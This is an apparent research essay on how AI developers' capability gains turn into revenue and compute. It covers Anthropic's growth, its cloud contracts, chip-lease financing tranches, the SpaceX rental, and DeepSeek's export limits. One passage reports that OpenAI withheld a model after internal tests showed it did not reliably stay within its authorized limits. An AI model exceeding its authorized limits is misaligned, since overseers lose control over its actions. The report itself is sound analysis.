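Anthropic fits the rule well if its models have gained around 15 points a year. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Revenue therefore grew about 9-fold in 2024 and 12-fold in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, it was 13 times what it had been in the same months of 2025.

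OpenAI fits the rule much less well. Between the end of 2025 and autumn 2026, its run rate grew about 2.5-fold while Anthropic's grew ninefold. Under the rule, OpenAI's models should have gained 6 points and Anthropic's 14. But the top place on the index has changed hands about every seven weeks, which is hard to explain if one leading developer was improving more than twice as fast as another. OpenAI's own plans don't follow the rule either. It has told investors to expect revenue to triple in 2027, which would correspond to a gain of only 7 points.

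Any such rule is based on the revenue histories of a handful of companies, two of which matter most. Their revenue and their scores both rise almost every quarter, and two series that rise steadily will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Anthropic also started from almost nothing, which makes tenfold growth much easier. The rule may still be useful for forecasting the leading companies' total revenue, but it is little help in estimating what one developer would gain by scoring three points higher than another.

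### Products, sales channels and general demand

Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming tool, in the first quarter of 2025, when the company's revenue was $376 million. Five quarters later, its quarterly revenue was 30 times higher, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data to investors, argues that Claude Code, rather than Anthropic's lead on benchmarks, protects the company from competitors. It puts the tool's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of coding work in large companies at 54 percent. The $2.5 billion is about a twentieth of Anthropic's annualized revenue in late May, so either the figure was out of date or most of the company's revenue came from other sources.

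It is also hard to separate a product from the model inside it. OpenAI had a similar tool, Codex, throughout the first half of 2026, yet Brockman admits that the company was barely part of the conversation about coding. Daily use of Codex has risen tenfold since early August, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a stronger and cheaper model. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, gives a less flattering explanation for the growth. He says that heavy users of Claude Code receive large bills and start looking for alternatives.

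The big cloud companies also helped. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales through Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, whose salespeople already dealt with most large firms. Distribution, sales and marketing cost Anthropic 19 percent of revenue, up from 10 percent a year earlier. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic counts these sales gross, before the cloud companies take their cut, which makes it look bigger relative to competitors that count them net. The cut can't be more than the 19 percent, so if that proportion has not changed, October's $81 billion would be at least $66 billion on a net basis. The accounting method therefore doesn't explain the ninefold increase.

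Some of the growth would have come to any competent developer, because companies everywhere were buying more AI. OpenAI's growth gives a rough measure of this general demand. Its run rate grew about 1.5-fold in the first half of 2026, a period Brockman describes as difficult, even though it had no clear lead and was losing business to Anthropic. It would have grown faster without those losses, so general demand alone would probably have produced more than 1.5-fold growth. Even if general demand doubled every developer's revenue, it would explain less than half of Anthropic's fivefold growth.

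Most of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had. A group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). We would expect this if better models were becoming reliable enough for firms to hand over one kind of task after another. But some of the increase reflected enthusiasm rather than finished work. Early in 2026 there was a craze for "tokenmaxxing", in which staff used as much AI as they could, and companies have since begun to monitor spending and limit their engineers' use.

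A benchmark lead doesn't guarantee sales. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 58.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet Mowshowitz lists Opus 4.8 among the models that people disliked. 赵 reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, claims its Kimi K3 beats the flagship American models on some benchmarks at a lower cost. Even if the claim is right, Moonshot would struggle to charge much for Kimi K3 because it is an open model that other companies can run themselves.

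The evidence supports the first premise, that a capability gain raises revenue, but in a weaker form than the revenue chart suggests. A developer needs a model good enough to do work that people will pay for, and OpenAI's experience in the spring shows how much a developer can lose when its model is worse at that work than a rival's. Once a model is good enough, price, product and distribution seem to matter about as much as another few points on a capability index.

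### When there are too few chips to serve customers

In spring 2026, demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's capacity, so the company imposed usage limits, and the service suffered outages. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay per use. They pay nothing for requests that fail, so outages directly reduce sales. A subscriber who hits a limit has already paid, so the limit doesn't reduce Anthropic's revenue that month, though the subscriber may not renew. Limiting subscribers could also free chips for the businesses that pay per use.

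Matt Murphy, of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, argues that compute, not model quality, limits demand for Anthropic's models. His firm has invested in Anthropic and benefits if other investors believe that customers are waiting for access. Anthropic also benefits from that belief, but it would risk lawsuits by making a false statement in its IPO filing, where it reports that it has consistently had more demand than compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

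If Murphy is right, revenue should rise when compute does. Anthropic's accounts don't settle whether Murphy is right. Its compute bill was about $5.5 billion in the second quarter, and figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) imply about $9.8 billion in the third, a rise of 77 percent. Revenue rose by 47 percent. If the amount of compute rose as much as the bill, the gap counts against Murphy, because that much extra compute should have let Anthropic serve the whole queue. But Anthropic bought much of the extra compute under short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more. If its average price rose by 20 percent, the amount of compute rose by about 47 percent, in line with revenue.

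Murphy also draws too sharp a contrast between compute and quality. In the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. It could serve more work from each chip, and customers were willing to pay well above the cost of serving them. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5 because of lower prices and greater efficiency. A model that needs less compute for the same task is better, and it also eases the compute shortage. Anthropic could have eased the shortage further by doing less research, since less than a third of its first-half compute spending went to serving customers.

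When chips are scarce, a developer can't earn much from a better model just by selling more of it. It has to raise the price, choose more profitable customers or get more output from each chip. Anthropic's margins suggest that it did some of this. In the first half of 2026 it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, although partner fees and marketing reduce the 85 cents to 66. Some of that margin comes from the model's quality and some from the chip shortage, which would let even a second-rate model sell at a good price.

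### Models that developers don't sell

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its strongest model, Mythos Preview, to selected partners because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic's revenue run rate still rose from over $30 billion in April to over $47 billion in late May. Customers were paying for Opus models, which were weaker than Mythos Preview, so revenue depended on the capability Anthropic was selling rather than the best it had.

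Anthropic has since found a way to sell more of what it builds. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one model, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable, but only vetted organizations working on cybersecurity and biomedical research can use Mythos. Most customers don't want exploits or help with dangerous biology, so Anthropic probably gives up little revenue by restricting those abilities.

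Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more. The company had planned to release the model in October but held it back after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. A developer can remove a dangerous subject from a general model more easily than it can sell an agent that exceeds its instructions. Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate that October. No one knows how much of that OpenAI would have won with GPT-6.1, but holding a model back costs more when a competitor has just released a good one.

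Investors can put money into a developer because of a model that customers can't buy. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May, a month after it announced Mythos Preview, but its run rate had also increased fivefold since December, which would be enough to justify a high valuation. Investors also react to bad news. OpenAI cut the valuation in its funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after its revenue turned out to be $20 billion lower than reported. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, most of the $141 billion it had ever raised, so a few billion more from a better model would have made little difference to what it could afford that summer.

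### How long the premium lasts

If a developer usually holds the top place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, the value of a lead depends heavily on whether customers stay after it ends. Anthropic added about $3 billion a month to its run rate in August and September and $10 billion in October. If Opus 5.5 was responsible for the whole $7 billion difference, which is a generous assumption, seven weeks of that extra growth would add about $11 billion to the run rate. Anthropic would earn about $11 billion from the new customers if they stayed for a year, but less than $1 billion if they left as soon as a rival took the lead.

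Customers who want to leave usually can, and some do so quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's long commitments to its suppliers with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. On OpenRouter, a service that lets businesses send each request to any of many models, OpenAI's share of spending relative to Anthropic rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s by early December.

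However, OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch. OpenAI's total revenue run rate stopped growing after September but did not fall, even as its share on OpenRouter dropped by more than a third. Subscribers tend to stay out of habit, and large firms build a supplier's model into their own software. More than half of Anthropic's larger customers now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30 percent at the end of 2025, which should make them slower to leave. The very largest customers are less dependable, as Meta and Microsoft spent billions on Anthropic's models and have since been steering their staff toward in-house tools.

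Prices fall more gradually than the seven weeks might suggest. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts that came with new models, together with contractual discounts, cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47. Growth had been 144 percent the quarter before, so falling prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. But the third quarter includes only a few days of September's Opus 5.5 discounts, so the fourth will be a harder test of whether prices fall gradually.

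Selling a strong model can also help rivals catch up. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33 billion in revenue over nine months. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these customers probably include other AI companies that trained their own models on Claude's answers.

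The delay from release to revenue depends on where the revenue comes from. When customers switch from a competitor or send more of the same work, the delay is about a month, as with GPT-5.6 in July and Opus 5.5 in October. Even then, a $10 billion increase in the run rate brings in only $2.5 billion over the following quarter. New kinds of work take much longer to spread. Claude Code came out in early 2025, and Anthropic's largest jump in revenue came 12 to 15 months later, after several better models had been released and thousands of firms had changed how they wrote software. A seven-week lead is therefore long enough to win customers from a competitor but far too short to collect most of the money from a new kind of work, which will go to whichever developers have models that do that work well a year later.

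## How revenue becomes chips: contracts, borrowing and outbidding

Most of the chip factories and data centers that will run over the next year already exist or are under construction, so a developer that suddenly has more money can get more compute mainly by taking a larger share of their capacity. It can sign long contracts for capacity that hasn't been built yet, find lenders who will buy chips and lease them to it, or rent chips that another company already holds. Anthropic did all three in 2026, and the filings for its stock market listing describe the terms in unusual detail.

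| Route | Example | Agreed | Chips arrive | How long the developer keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long contract | Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | From 2027 | Years |
| Borrowing against future rent | $34.5 billion chip financing | Early 2026, for much of it | In stages, from mid-2026 | Five-year lease |
| Short-term rental | SpaceX | May 2026 | Within weeks | Until either side gives 90 days' notice |

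The fastest route is also the one on which a developer can lose the chips soonest.

### How much compute could change hands

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15 percent of the running total. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier AI divisions probably used only about half of that. The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company has published the electrical capacity of its data centers.

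Other users use the remaining chips to choose posts and advertisements for social networks, serve ordinary cloud customers, run open models, and do research in fields such as biology and robotics. Suppose a developer with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents wants 50% more. It would need another 850,000, about a tenth of the roughly 8 million that the five leading developers don't use. At $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year H100 contract in March 2026, they would cost about $17 billion a year. The actual cost would be higher, because bidding on that scale would push up rents and because many current users have contracts or, like Meta's advertising business, earn good money from their chips. But because these chips already exist, a nearly fixed world supply limits any one developer much less than it limits all developers together.

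Developers will have less room to expand in this way later. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world total tripled each year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute between them and grow at OpenAI's rate, while the world total keeps tripling. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Long before that, they would be bidding mostly against each other and the other large developers, so a developer that gained compute would mostly be taking it from close rivals.

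### Contracts for capacity that nobody has built yet

In October 2025 Google agreed to provide Anthropic with well over a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2026, including up to a million TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that the deal was worth tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic was reportedly on track for $9 billion in annual revenue at the time. Some of the chips that served its customers during the 2026 boom therefore came from a contract it had signed beforehand.

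In April 2026 Anthropic signed a larger agreement with Google and Broadcom, which helps design and supplies Google's TPUs. The agreement covers about 3.5 gigawatts, with deliveries from 2027 through 2031, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic also expanded its contract with Amazon that month, aiming to have a gigawatt of Amazon's chips running before the end of the year. Anthropic generally buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, Tom's Hardware reports.

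Suppliers want a firm spending commitment in return for building so much capacity. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes the draft prospectus on the Google contract: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon contract has similar terms. In its amended filing of early November, Anthropic committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. A late data center therefore delays both Anthropic's payments and its access to chips.

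The promises to these three companies were about $24 billion larger than in the draft Reuters saw in September. So a fast-growing developer can quickly add to its long contracts. But the added capacity is for 2027 and later, so a gain made in the autumn of 2026 has little effect through these contracts before then.

### What the totals count

Press reports put Anthropic's commitments between $517 billion and about $900 billion. The figures cover different things, and Anthropic kept signing contracts between reports.

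Reuters' total of $518 billion for six Anthropic partners matches the sum of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for leases of Broadcom equipment, up to $84.5 billion for renting chips from xAI, and about $20 billion for AMD. About 80 percent of the total is non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Most of the rest is the xAI rental, which Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice, so it may never owe a good deal of the total. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives a nearly identical total but counts the deals signed within eleven months.

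UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* relays Fortune's estimate of $542 billion to $567 billion for Anthropic's computing commitments. That range combines $417 billion of agreements that start in 2026 and 2027 with capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reaches $750 billion by adding deals still under negotiation to existing commitments of more than $600 billion. Tom's Hardware and Mowshowitz both put the total at roughly $800 billion, based on the public filing of 26 October. MarketWatch estimates $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that this figure mixes commitments with possible spending.

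Anthropic later published its own total, $895.4 billion, and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. Only $70.7 billion of that, or 8 percent, is due by the end of September 2027, and much of the rest extends through 2045, as Observer reports. Even so, $70.7 billion is about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. The $70.7 billion figure is a much better guide to its near-term compute than any of the larger totals.

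About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less certain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that this part can be terminated or depends on a supplier obtaining financing, buildings or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of a contract with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure a lease on its building. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027.

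### Borrowing against future rent

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies buy the chips and construct the buildings, largely with borrowed money, and Anthropic's promise to pay rent helps them borrow.

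Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a group of lenders that committed $34.5 billion to finance the purchase of more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

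The debt comes in three layers, called tranches, with different interest rates and different protection:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive the $20 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get back $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. Broadcom can take over the lease instead of having the racks sold. Its reported maximum exposure is $29 billion.

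The full amount may never be outstanding at once. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and expect to have paid out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. This keeps them from lending much more than the equipment is worth. It also means that a financing deal this size takes more than a year to become a gigawatt of working chips.

B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats that amount as an upper limit on what the backstop is worth, because B lenders are also repaid last.

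A similar arrangement pays for the buildings that house the chips. Companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1,428 megawatts for computing equipment. They rent the space to Fluidstack, a cloud company that serves Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the debt still carries 7.75 percent interest. Epoch AI suggests that lenders there are worried about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's support.

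### Capability, expectations or suppliers' interests

Anthropic announced this building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and much of the debt was in place before revenue jumped in 2026. If rent on the chips has to repay all $34.5 billion over five years, the rent would be roughly $8 billion a year. That would have taken nearly all of Anthropic's revenue at the time of the announcement, leaving little for staff, buildings or other chips, so the lenders can't have been relying on the revenue it already had.

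They were relying partly on growth. Anthropic's revenue had risen about tenfold in each of the two previous years, which could not have happened without good models. Capability therefore helped to buy these chips, but it was the capability of models released in 2024 and 2025, and a model released in the spring of 2026 contributed little. Sales of the earlier models created expectations of growth, which helped to raise debt for chips that are still arriving in 2027.

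They were also relying on Broadcom, which supports 87 percent of the chip debt and sells the equipment that the debt pays for. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs to offer such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which supports financing for some of its own large customers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Google designs the TPUs, owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it. When Google backed the rent at Lake Mariner, it also received rights to acquire shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf.

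Broadcom would probably not have given the same guarantee to a developer that nobody expected to grow. Few companies can use a gigawatt of TPUs, and being one of them matters a great deal. But I see no sign in the terms that Anthropic had to rank first among them. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028, serving several frontier developers, including OpenAI.

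Revenue growth seems to have improved Anthropic's terms in a later deal. On 26 October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance another special-purpose company, which will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that deliveries start in 2027. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will cover any shortfall between what the equipment sells for and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount. For example, if Anthropic defaulted while owing $60 billion and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion, or 68 percent of the financing, compared with 84 percent in the earlier deal. Lenders apparently accepted more of the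 risk once Anthropic's revenue had grown, although they may have charged more interest in return.

Some of Anthropic's contracts tie its funding directly to its revenue. Under a March 2026 agreement, it can pay part of its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that Broadcom can exchange for shares. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which accumulates instead of requiring cash payments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price, so that $85 of debt buys $100 of shares. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion in interest a year. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

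These clauses are good evidence for the purchase premise, since a developer that sells less can end up with less money for chips or higher financing costs. But they require Anthropic only to reach a minimum level of sales, not to have a better model than OpenAI.

### Renting chips that another company already has

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data center xAI built in Memphis, from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. It soon added part of the successor, Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while capacity ramped up. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic got access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and had doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits by 20 May.

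The order of events here fits the claim well. Anthropic's revenue jumped, it ran short of compute, and within weeks it was using chips that it would not otherwise have had. The arrangement's maximum value then grew from about $45 billion in May to $84.5 billion in the September draft of the prospectus and $120.5 billion by October. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, nearly as much as it spent each month on all its compute in the third quarter.

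Renting compute at short notice costs more than a long contract, and short-term compute made up $5 billion of Anthropic's bill in the third quarter, about half of the total. Anthropic attributes its $567 million operating loss that quarter mainly to this expense and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. It does not name the supplier, but SpaceX reports about $5 billion of revenue that quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

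The price shows how far extra revenue goes. Another reported rental cost $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. There are about 730 hours in a month and 8,760 in a year, so:

$900 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11 per GPU-hour

$10 billion ÷ ($11.20 × 8,760) ≈ 100,000 GPUs for a year

If these were H100s, $10 billion would rent about 6 percent of the stock that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At that price they are more likely to be Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which each do about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so the share would be about 15 percent. But Epoch AI expected the two leading developers' compute to grow roughly fourfold again in 2026. That growth would bring OpenAI's stock to nearly 7 million H100-equivalents, and the same Blackwell rental would be less than 4 percent of it. The SpaceX deal of May was cheaper, at no more than $7.80 per GPU-hour, and $10 billion would rent nearly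 150,000 GPUs at that rate.

By a generous estimate, Opus 5.5 would earn Anthropic $11 billion over a year if the new customers stay. If Anthropic spent all of it renting chips at $11 an hour, its compute would probably grow by less than a tenth. The revenue from a single successful model can therefore pay for a useful but modest number of chips at short notice. Anthropic rented much more compute in 2026 because several models and a great deal of new demand had increased its revenue several times over.

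Either side can end the rental with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Under the current terms, either company can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, so Anthropic could lose all these chips by the end of May. Musk has called the deal short-term "because we might need the compute back," according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. But Anthropic may be the one to end it, because it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available.

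The notice period is a serious weakness if the developer needs the chips during a critical period. A company that leases out chips and also trains frontier models would have the most reason to reclaim them just when AI research seemed most valuable. Ninety days' notice is short compared with most estimates of how long a critical period might last. A five-year lease or a contract with Google is much safer, but a developer has to arrange those well in advance.

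### When lenders hesitate

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, but by October several people in the business disagreed. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among lenders. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that financing could become a bigger problem than shortages of chips, memory or electricity, according to Realtid's *Vd:ar pekar ut en möjlig flaskhals i AI-boomen*. Broadcom guarantees some of the largest loans in the industry, so Tan has a close view of what lenders will accept.

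Borrowing has become more expensive. Money.ro's *Boomul AI se lovește de zidul dobânzilor* puts the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds at about 5.17 percent in September, roughly a point higher than at the start of the year. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in AI projects, had to pay 9.75 percent on one set of seven-year bonds. Higher rates are a minor burden for a developer with Anthropic's sales. Another percentage point of interest on $34.5 billion costs $345 million a year, about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

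A refusal to lend would do more damage. The companies that have come closest to being refused are "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. A lender quoted by Money.ro says about 20 of them may now be able to raise money, compared with the 50 the market might once have considered. Yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds rose to about 15 percent in October, and Nebius failed to sell a planned bond issue in September, though it later got a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup. SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay đầu tư hạ tầng* reports that banks are now more carefully examining even loans guaranteed by companies such as Google. Lenders have reason for caution even if demand for AI holds up, because, as Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* points out, a finished data center earns nothing until it has electricity.

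The $63 billion deal shows that the largest developers could still borrow in late October. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September. Its stock market listing and a private sale of shares would bring in another $84.6 billion after fees, on the terms it proposed on 10 November. The buyers in the private sale include Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, all of which sell chips or computing time to Anthropic.

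Tight credit could strengthen the link between revenue and chips. When chips are the only scarce input, much of a developer's extra money goes into higher rents. If neoclouds can't borrow, they drop out of the bidding, and a developer with cash and a strong income can buy chips they would have bought. But Anthropic relies on some of these companies to build capacity for it, and it warns investors that contracted capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if its suppliers lose their financing.

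The August and October reports also partly cover different years. Memory and advanced wafers already limit what a developer can get in 2027, however much it borrows. Loans refused in late 2026 would mostly reduce the number of data centers that open in 2028 and later. I expect money to matter more for those years than Epoch AI's case study suggests, because lenders were more eager when they made the loans it examined.

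### Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending

Between the end of 2025 and autumn 2026, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue run rate to OpenAI's rose about 3.6-fold. If revenue quickly became compute, Anthropic's compute should also have grown much faster than OpenAI's in 2026.

Anthropic gained much less on OpenAI in compute spending than in revenue. It spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 and will have spent about $29 billion in 2026, four times as much, if its fourth quarter matches its third. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much. On these figures, Anthropic's compute spending rises from 46 percent of OpenAI's to 57 percent. That is an increase of only about a quarter, while its revenue relative to OpenAI's grew 3.6-fold. Some of the added spending also went to expensive rentals.

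The comparison covers only one year, and OpenAI's $50 billion was planned spending. Anthropic may spend more in the fourth quarter than in the third, and it will start paying for many of the contracts it signed in 2026 only from 2027. But Anthropic's own figures are also consistent with revenue turning into compute slowly. In the second quarter, its revenue was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

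OpenAI's spending also kept growing through a spring in which it was losing customers to Anthropic. In 2025 it had signed agreements for 10 gigawatts of chips from Nvidia, 6 gigawatts from AMD, and $300 billion of computing over five years from Oracle. This supply did not depend on whether its next model was better than Claude. A developer that has a bad half-year after signing such contracts can still get its chips, as long as investors and suppliers continue to support it.

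### xAI and DeepSeek

At the end of 2025 xAI had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, probably more than half as many as Anthropic. It didn't have the best model, and its sales were far below Anthropic's, but Musk could raise money and build data centers quickly. A few months later xAI was renting an entire data center to a competitor, probably because it didn't need all its chips to serve its own customers. The rental also gave SpaceX a large new source of revenue as it prepared to sell shares to the public, which may have been another motive.

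The case shows that a developer can buy many chips without leading in capability, and that having them does not guarantee a lead. It also supports the claim in one important way, because the chips went to the company whose models customers were queuing to use. xAI continued its frontier research, though. While it rented out the older site, it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, which it planned to expand to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

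DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had a very good model but could not freely buy chips. In January 2025 it released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on many tests at a much lower price. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier on the day of the release, and in February he joined other business leaders at a meeting with President Xi Jinping. The first invitation must have come before R1 was famous, though DeepSeek's previous model had already attracted attention. The second is more likely to have been a response to R1's success.

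DeepSeek had official favor and money but could not get an unrestricted supply of the best chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a license before exporting the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money. In April 2025, three months after R1 came out, the United States extended the license requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Some members of Congress had cited DeepSeek's success to argue for this restriction, but officials had been considering it before R1, so the model may only have strengthened an existing case. The government reversed course on the H20 that summer.

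Beijing's support may have helped DeepSeek obtain Chinese chips, but Chinese factories cannot buy the EUV machines they need to match TSMC's output. Demand for DeepSeek's models also does not necessarily bring it compute, because the models are open and other companies can run them without paying DeepSeek.

American developers don't face this obstacle, and the export controls may help them a little, since chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to other buyers. Their compute depends on money, contracts signed in time and the goodwill of a few suppliers. DeepSeek's experience shows that access to compute can also require a government's permission, and that an impressive model may make the government less willing to give it.

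## Getting more from the chips a developer already has

A developer can move its own chips from one task to another within days and start running better software on them within weeks or months, so both changes could matter even in a short critical period. Neither requires a supplier, lender or export license.

### Customers or research

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates from the company's IPO filing that $2.38 billion of this (27 percent) went to serving customers and at least $5.93 billion (66 percent) to training, research and staff use of Claude. The remaining 7 percent is unassigned.

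Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If it had moved a tenth of its research compute to customers, it could have done 25 percent more work for them and earned about $4 billion more at the same rate. The customers still waiting would probably have paid a lower rate. But even at half the rate, Anthropic would have earned more than three times what the chips cost, so it gave up a lot of revenue for its research.

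In a critical period, a developer might want to move chips from customers to research. If Anthropic had turned away every customer and given its researchers the chips that served them, its research compute would have risen by 40 percent. A developer that split its chips evenly between customers and research could double its research compute this way. Customers therefore pay for chips that researchers could take over in an emergency, which supports the claim that commercial success brings useful compute.

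Using the reserve would be expensive because customers might never come back and some of Anthropic's funding depends on revenue targets. But the company could survive for a while, since at the end of September its cash, short-term investments and bank credit were about twice what it had committed to pay for compute over the following year. Most of the chips could be moved from serving Claude to training it. In an investor video that Willison (2026) transcribed on his blog, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says the company both trains and serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

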